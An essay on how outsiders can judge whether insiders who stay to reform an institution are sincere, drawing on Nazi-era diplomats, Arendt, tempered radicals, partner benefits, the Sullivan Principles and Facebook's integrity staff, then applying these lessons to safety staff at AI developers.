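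In 1949 an American tribunal at Nuremberg sentenced Ernst von Weizsäcker, the former state secretary of the German foreign ministry, to seven years in prison. The tribunal later reversed his conviction for helping to plan aggressive war and reduced the sentence to five years, and the American authorities released him in 1950. One of the three judges had dissented from the verdict, and Winston Churchill called the prosecution a deadly error. In 2010 a commission of historians appointed by the German foreign ministry found that German diplomats had taken an active part in the persecution of the Jews, and that former diplomats had later spread a flattering story about their resistance.

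The court's method would also work on claims about less terrible matters. An insider who says she stays to prevent something worse is describing years of work, and nobody can test that claim as a whole. An outsider can instead ask about one decision on which the company wanted her opinion and she could have objected, and find out what she wrote.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt went further than the judges. In her 1964 essay "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship", she rejected the argument that a person who faces two evils has a duty to choose the lesser. People who choose the lesser evil, she wrote, "forget very quickly that they chose evil". She also thought that the Nazi regime had used the argument. It introduced its measures against the Jews gradually, and at each stage officials told themselves that refusing to co-operate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.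 In her account, most of the people who refused to take part had asked whether they could live with themselves if they did certain things, rather than working out the consequences.

Her argument is strongest when the evils come in small steps. An official then needs to compare each step with what he would have accepted on his first day.

Arendt's argument against staying in office seems too strong as a rule for everyone. In September 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German official in occupied Copenhagen, learned that the occupiers were about to round up the Danish Jews, and he warned Danish politicians. More than 7,000 Jews escaped to Sweden. If he had resigned on principle a year earlier, he would have had no warning to give. Arendt could answer that many more officials merely said they were waiting for such a chance.

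### Telling resistance from excuse

Records made at the time are the best place to start, because the people who wrote them couldn't yet know which side would later be judged right. Ball's memoranda prove that he opposed the escalation of 1965, though the minutes of other meetings show that he didn't always say so. Historians should prefer originals to later copies, which can omit words. The Franck committee began its report by calling nuclear power's possibilities as a weapon "staggering", but the Federation of American Scientists' copy of *The "Franck Report"* leaves that word out of the sentence.

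According to the Carnegie Council's *Lessons in Disaster* (2009), Robert McNamara admitted in his 1995 memoir that he had lost faith in the Vietnam War as early as 1967 but had stayed in office as its passionate advocate. The admission is probably true, since it brought him a great deal of abuse, but it came too late to help the people sent to fight in the war.

Written records are a poor guide to an official's doubts when writing them down could get him killed, so a historian has to look at what he risked in other ways. Adam von Trott and Hans-Bernd von Haeften, who also worked in the German Foreign Office, joined the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler, and the regime hanged them both. Weizsäcker accepted an honorary rank in the SS and later a promotion. That doesn't prove he was insincere, since a secret opponent might have accepted them too, but it means his career can't be used as evidence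 in his favor. A person can also sacrifice a great deal and change nothing, as Rotblat did in 1944.

Witnesses best support an official's claim of resistance when they have nothing to gain from it. Former German diplomats often vouched for one another after the war, but many of them needed the same excuse. The Danes who received Duckwitz's warning had no reason to flatter a German official. The evidence for Fritz Kolbe, another employee of the Foreign Office, was stronger still, because the Americans kept the approximately 1,600 secret documents that he smuggled to their intelligence service in Switzerland from 1943. After the war, many of his former colleagues regarded him as a traitor, and the new foreign ministry would not take him back, though it employed many diplomats who said that they had resisted quietly while in their posts.

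## What happened to employees who tried to reform their own companies?

Unlike governments, companies rarely open their archives, so outsiders learn about reformers inside them mostly from interviews, surveys and leaks. Much of the research uses the term "tempered radical", which Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully (1995) introduced in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*. It describes someone who is committed to their organisation and also to a cause at odds with its dominant culture. "Tempered" is a pun that can mean moderate, toughened like steel, or inclined to lose one's temper.

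### Why both sides suspect them

Colleagues often think a tempered radical is too extreme, while people who share her cause think she is too timid. Each side may suspect her of putting on an act for the other. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Meyerson & Scully (1995) on “Tempered radicalism”*, quotes the researchers' answer that she doesn't have one identity that is "true" and another that is "staged". Ruth could sincerely want her company to succeed and also want it to slow down, so she could defend it at a conference and criticise it over dinner without lying either time.

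Some tactics that help tempered radicals inside a company make them harder for outsiders to trust. Meyerson (2004), in *The Tempered Radicals*, advises them to put their aims in language that powerful people accept, and to appear to conform while working for change behind the scenes. Her main example is Barbara Waugh, who was planning a sustainability conference at Hewlett-Packard when the company cancelled all conferences to save money. Waugh renamed hers a "customer visit", removed the posters that called it a conference, and let interested staff know they could come. About the event, which 150 people attended in September 1998, she said, "It was really smoke and mirrors." The tactic seems to have worked, since the company later had a network of about 500 employees interested in sustainability and gave preference to greener suppliers. But an outsider could reasonably wonder whether an employee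 who is skilled at telling managers what they like to hear does the same with everyone else.

Tempered radicals also look for "small wins", modest changes that they can complete and others can see. CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism*, a later summary by Meyerson and Scully, describes women engineers at a software company who noticed that administrative assistants were excluded from a bonus for meeting a deadline, although they had worked late too. The engineers objected, and senior managers agreed to include the assistants but said they had intended to all along, which leaves an outsider unsure who deserves the credit even for a change this small.

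A series of small wins can attract allies and show how much change a company will tolerate. But Glessmer notes that people who take whatever opportunities come up may lose sight of the larger problem. Ruth might win a better test, a clearer report and an extra week before a release, yet find after three years that her company is building dangerous models as fast as ever. Meyerson herself thinks a large, specific change usually requires people to act together.

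CGO Insights warns that people who learn to be insiders may become less likely to use their position to press for change. A similar problem kept officials quiet about Vietnam. Allies outside the company can remind a tempered radical of what she came to do, but at OpenAI it has recently become dangerous to have outside contacts.

This research describes tactics better than it shows that they work. Meyerson first interviewed 30 people, then 182 in three companies and 56 others who called themselves "change agents". People who had tried to change a company and given up would be less likely to describe themselves that way. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a 2023 study based on 25 interviews with AI ethics workers, found that colleagues mostly liked the workers' stated goals, but that the workers still met several kinds of friction when they tried to carry them out. *Making Transparency Advocates*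 (2024) recommends tempered radicalism to people who work on responsible AI, but also observes that companies often act because of outside pressure rather than because their leaders want to.

### Health insurance for same-sex partners

American employers commonly provide health insurance for their workers' husbands and wives. In the early 1990s same-sex couples could not marry anywhere in the United States, so gay employees began asking for the same coverage for their partners. No major corporation offered it in 1990, according to *Working It Out* (Raeburn, 2004). By 1996, 28 Fortune 500 companies offered it, and by June 2006, 263 did (CNN Money, 2006).

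Raeburn found that most of the companies that adopted the benefits did so only after groups of lesbian, gay and bisexual employees had pressed for them. She surveyed 94 companies, including some without such groups, and interviewed members of 69 employee networks and ten executives. The pressure may not have caused the changes, because employees may have found it easier to organise at companies that were already sympathetic. But the groups were active at so many companies that they probably made some difference.

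Briscoe and Safford (2008), in *The Nixon-in-China Effect*, studied how the benefits spread through the Fortune 500 between 1990 and 2005. They found that ordinary companies began adopting them widely after companies known for resisting activists had done so. The title refers to President Nixon's 1972 visit to communist China. Nixon was a famous anti-communist, so other governments took the visit as a sign that dealing with China was no longer so controversial.

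Suppose a personnel director fears that offering the benefits will make his company look as if it has given in to activists. A company that often gives in might adopt a controversial benefit 60% of the time and an uncontroversial one 80% of the time. If it adopts the benefits, he learns little about whether they are controversial, because the likelihood ratio is only 1.3. A company that nearly always refuses might adopt a controversial benefit 1% of the time and an uncontroversial one 20% of the time, a ratio of 20. He learns much more from the second company's decision, just as an outsider learns more from a warning by an employee who usually defends her employer.

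The effect of employee groups depended on the company. At companies prone to activism, a group made adoption more likely. Briscoe and Safford found that at ordinary companies, a group made the company more responsive to what other companies had already done, presumably because someone was there to tell the personnel director about it. The stubborn companies may have adopted because public opinion changed, and the same change could have led the others to adopt. Ghosh (2021) raises a similar question about how much credit belongs to activists and how much to companies copying one another.

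It helped that the demand was cheap to meet and the result was easy to verify. The Human Rights Campaign's *Establishing Domestic Partner Benefits* puts the cost at 1 to 3% of what a company spends on benefits. Benefits are nearly 20% of total pay, so the cost would be at most about 0.6% of total pay. The Human Rights Campaign lobbied for the benefits and had a reason to choose a low figure, but even double that would be a small expense for a large company. Nobody had to take the employees' word for the result, because the first claim would show whether a company had provided the cover it promised.

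### Leon Sullivan's deadline

Leon Sullivan was a Baptist minister in Philadelphia and a civil rights activist who joined the board of General Motors in 1971. He urged GM and other American companies to leave South Africa, where apartheid denied black people political rights and segregated them by law. By 1975, according to The Harvard Crimson, he had not persuaded any of them to leave, so he tried instead to change how they operated there.

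On 1 March 1977, Leon Sullivan launched the Sullivan Principles, a voluntary code of conduct, with twelve companies as its first signatories (Webb 2023, *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible*). Signatories promised to desegregate their workplaces, pay equal wages for equal work, train and promote black workers, and improve those workers' lives outside work. By October 1981, 144 of the about 350 American companies in South Africa had signed, according to Schmidt's *One Step--in the Wrong Direction*.

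Her title gives one side's opinion of the code. Opponents of apartheid complained that it made companies respectable while they kept doing business under a racist government. Conservatives disliked it too. Huber (1984), in *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, called it a "bureaucratic quagmire" and quoted Sullivan as saying, "I'm not here to keep American companies in South Africa." At the time, outsiders had little way of knowing whether Sullivan meant it.

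Sullivan had a consulting firm, Arthur D. Little, grade the companies each year, largely on the companies' own reports. Seidman, in *Monitoring Multinationals*, found this monitoring "problematic" because managers paid more attention to what the graders emphasised than to the substance. If graders count scholarships, for example, a company can earn a good mark by funding them without changing how it promotes people. She also concluded that companies would not have accepted the code without an organised protest movement, and that they complied only under sustained pressure from that movement.

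In 1985 Sullivan publicly announced that if South Africa had not ended apartheid by the end of May 1987, he would ask every American company to leave and the United States to impose a total embargo. (The Christian Science Monitor quoted him as saying 7 May, but later reports give 31 May.) He also found allies who could hurt the companies. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sullivan Warns Withdrawal of U.S. Firms in S. Africa Could Snowball* that managers of $50 billion in pension funds, school funds and other investments had made commitments to him.

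Sullivan followed through in early June 1987, after the deadline passed. He asked nearly 200 U.S. companies to leave South Africa within nine months and urged President Reagan to break off diplomatic relations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*.

Until then, both a sincere reformer and an apologist for the companies might have said that progress was slow but real. As with other conditional promises, keeping the deadline was much stronger evidence of sincerity than setting it. If a sincere reformer would keep such a promise 80% of the time and an apologist 10% of the time, an outsider who had thought the two equally likely should now be 89% confident that Sullivan was sincere. People who had doubted him changed their minds. Michigan Citizen (1987) reported that black leaders across the country rallied to the "moderate" minister. *Disinvestment*,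 a South African account, said he acted "true to his threat", though the Zulu leader Mangosuthu Buthelezi regretted his decision.

The deadline was much weaker evidence that he was right. He admitted, against his own interest, that ten years of work under his name had not ended apartheid, but everyone could already see that. His admission did not show whether withdrawal would end it. In December 1986, when companies were already leaving, The Christian Science Monitor's *US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups* warned that black organisations could lose a major source of money, since signatories had given $200 million to community projects since 1977.

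His test was also strange for a workplace code, because nobody could expect equal pay at a car plant to bring down a government in two years. A test of the code itself would have measured, for instance, how many black managers each signatory employed by 1987. An insider who sets a condition that almost certainly won't be met can prove that she keeps her word, but she won't learn whether her method worked.

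The companies' council promised to keep following Sullivan's code without his approval, and one of its chairmen, Allan Murray of the oil company Mobil, said they would "have to carry out the Sullivan Principles without Sullivan", according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). By then, more than 100 American companies had already sold their South African businesses. Congress had imposed sanctions in 1986, and investors were pressing companies to leave, so Sullivan's deadline was probably one of several reasons they left.

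He also kept his seat on GM's board after declaring his own reform a failure. People who argue about whether safety staff should quit tend to overlook this option. It was easier for him than it would be for Ruth, because he had a church and a following that GM couldn't take away.

### What Facebook's integrity staff could not change

Facebook, now Meta, employed "integrity" staff to study and reduce harms such as misinformation and hate speech. Frances Haugen joined in 2019 as a product manager for political misinformation. In December 2020, a month after the American presidential election, the company broke up its Civic Integrity team. Facebook said it had merged the team into a larger group so that its work could reach further. OpenAI later gave a similar explanation for closing its superalignment team. Haugen left Facebook in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal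 documents, which she gave to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

People who still worked at Facebook wrote many of the documents. In 2018 the company changed its news feed to favour posts that were likely to attract comments and reshares. Its researchers then found that this rewarded angry and misleading posts, and they suggested changes. One was to stop giving posts a boost when they seemed likely to spread through long chains of reshares. By the Journal's account, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, accepted this for posts about politics and health in 2020 but was reluctant to go further. According to a colleague's summary of his views, the company wouldn't make the wider change if it materially reduced the interactions that the feed was designed to increase. Integrity staff could therefore study almost any problem and fix some of them, but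 not when a fix would too greatly reduce what the company was trying to maximise.

Facebook replied that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, managed nobody, and never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. This was a fair reason to discount her opinion of the executives' motives, but not to discount memos that other people had written, which Facebook did not claim were forgeries.

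The company had a better answer on one famous slide, an authentic document that could mislead readers who weren't there when it was presented. On it, researchers at Instagram, which Facebook owns, wrote that "we make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Facebook pointed out that this meant one in three of the girls who already had such issues. If 40 of every 100 girls had them, for example, the claim would apply to about 13 of the 100. The company added that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it did harm.

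Haugen also chose what to copy, so outsiders may have seen more of the proposals that failed than of those that succeeded. Facebook could have corrected this by listing every fix that integrity staff had proposed and what happened to each, but it instead published two sets of slides with critical notes.

Zuckerberg asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would have built such a large research programme. But a company may study a problem to fix the parts that cost little to fix, or to prepare for criticism, and only its decisions show which reason it had. He also argued, with some merit, that attacking companies for studying their own effects would discourage others from doing the same. That October, Facebook made some of its internal discussions of integrity work private to reduce leaks, which presumably made things harder for the staff who stayed.

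Facebook suspended its plan for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the Journal's first article. Attorneys general from 44 states and territories had already objected to the plan in May, so the leak was not the only pressure on the company. Still, the articles seem to have quickly brought about a change that internal research on teenagers had not.

### The cases side by side

The three cases differ on four points that could help an outsider guess whether an insider's efforts will come to anything.

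| | Partner benefits | Sullivan Principles | Facebook's integrity staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the demand cheap for the company? | Yes | The workplace code fairly cheap, withdrawal much less so | Only if it cost little engagement |
| Could outsiders verify the result? | Easily | Partly, through grades based on companies' own reports | Hardly at all before the leak |
| Did insiders have outside allies? | Yes, gay rights groups | Yes, protesters and investors | Few who could see the evidence before 2021 |
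| Had they said what failure would look like? | There was little need, because a refusal was obvious | Yes, from 1985 | Not in public |

Three cases are too few to show which of these factors matters most, and the factors are related. Employees can more easily win a demand that requires little of the company, and a company that has granted such a demand has no reason to hide the result. How much a demand requires of the company probably explains a great deal, as it seems to at AI developers.

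The code's $200 million for community projects came to roughly $150,000 a year for each of about 140 signatories over nearly ten years. Closing a profitable subsidiary would usually cost far more. The companies accepted Sullivan's requests while they were less expensive, but their council rejected his call for a general withdrawal.

Outside allies mattered most when they had something the company wanted. Investors could sell the company's shares, and gay employees could leave for a rival that insured their partners. Facebook's researchers had sympathisers at universities who couldn't see the internal data and so had little to threaten the company with.

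### Where AI developers fit

AI developers most resemble the companies that adopted partner benefits when their staff ask for something easy to grant and visible to outsiders, such as a clear, published rule on talking to outside researchers. AI developers compete for scarce employees, as technology companies did in the 1990s. Briscoe and Safford's findings also suggest that staff elsewhere would have a much better argument if a company that had fought every AI regulation admitted embedded evaluators. Anthropic is known for worrying about safety, so when it admits them, a rival's board may learn only that Anthropic is still worried.

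Companies are less likely to copy a slowdown than to copy insurance for employees' partners. The insurance costs a company about the same whatever other companies do, and may attract staff, but a company that slows down alone gives its competitors a lead.

The developers' safety frameworks are more like the Sullivan Principles. They let a company continue an activity that some critics want it to stop, on condition that it behaves well, and the company helps choose who checks. An evaluator who grades a developer against its own framework could repeat the mistake Seidman describes, because staff may work to satisfy the evaluator's list while a danger that isn't on it grows. AI insiders also have less independence than Sullivan had, and the outcome they fear most is harder to measure. Anyone could see in 1987 that apartheid had not ended, but a model may show no visible sign of having become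 dangerous until it does something terrible.

Facebook's researchers are the closest match for Ruth's daily work, because they could measure a problem but other people decided what to do about it. AI safety staff have some advantages over them. California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, many executives say openly that they share their staff's fears, and an evaluator with access can test a model without waiting to see how it affects millions of users. But a company can dissolve an AI safety team as easily as Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity, and the pressure to release the next model may be stronger than the pressure at Facebook to increase comments and reshares.

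Ruth could set a public deadline, as Sullivan did, but choose a better test. She might announce that she is staying to get her company to publish its rules on outside contact and every recommendation to delay a release, and that if it has done neither by the end of 2027, she will say publicly that her attempt has failed. Her managers might dismiss her for the announcement, but that would give outsiders some early evidence of how the company responds to reform from within.
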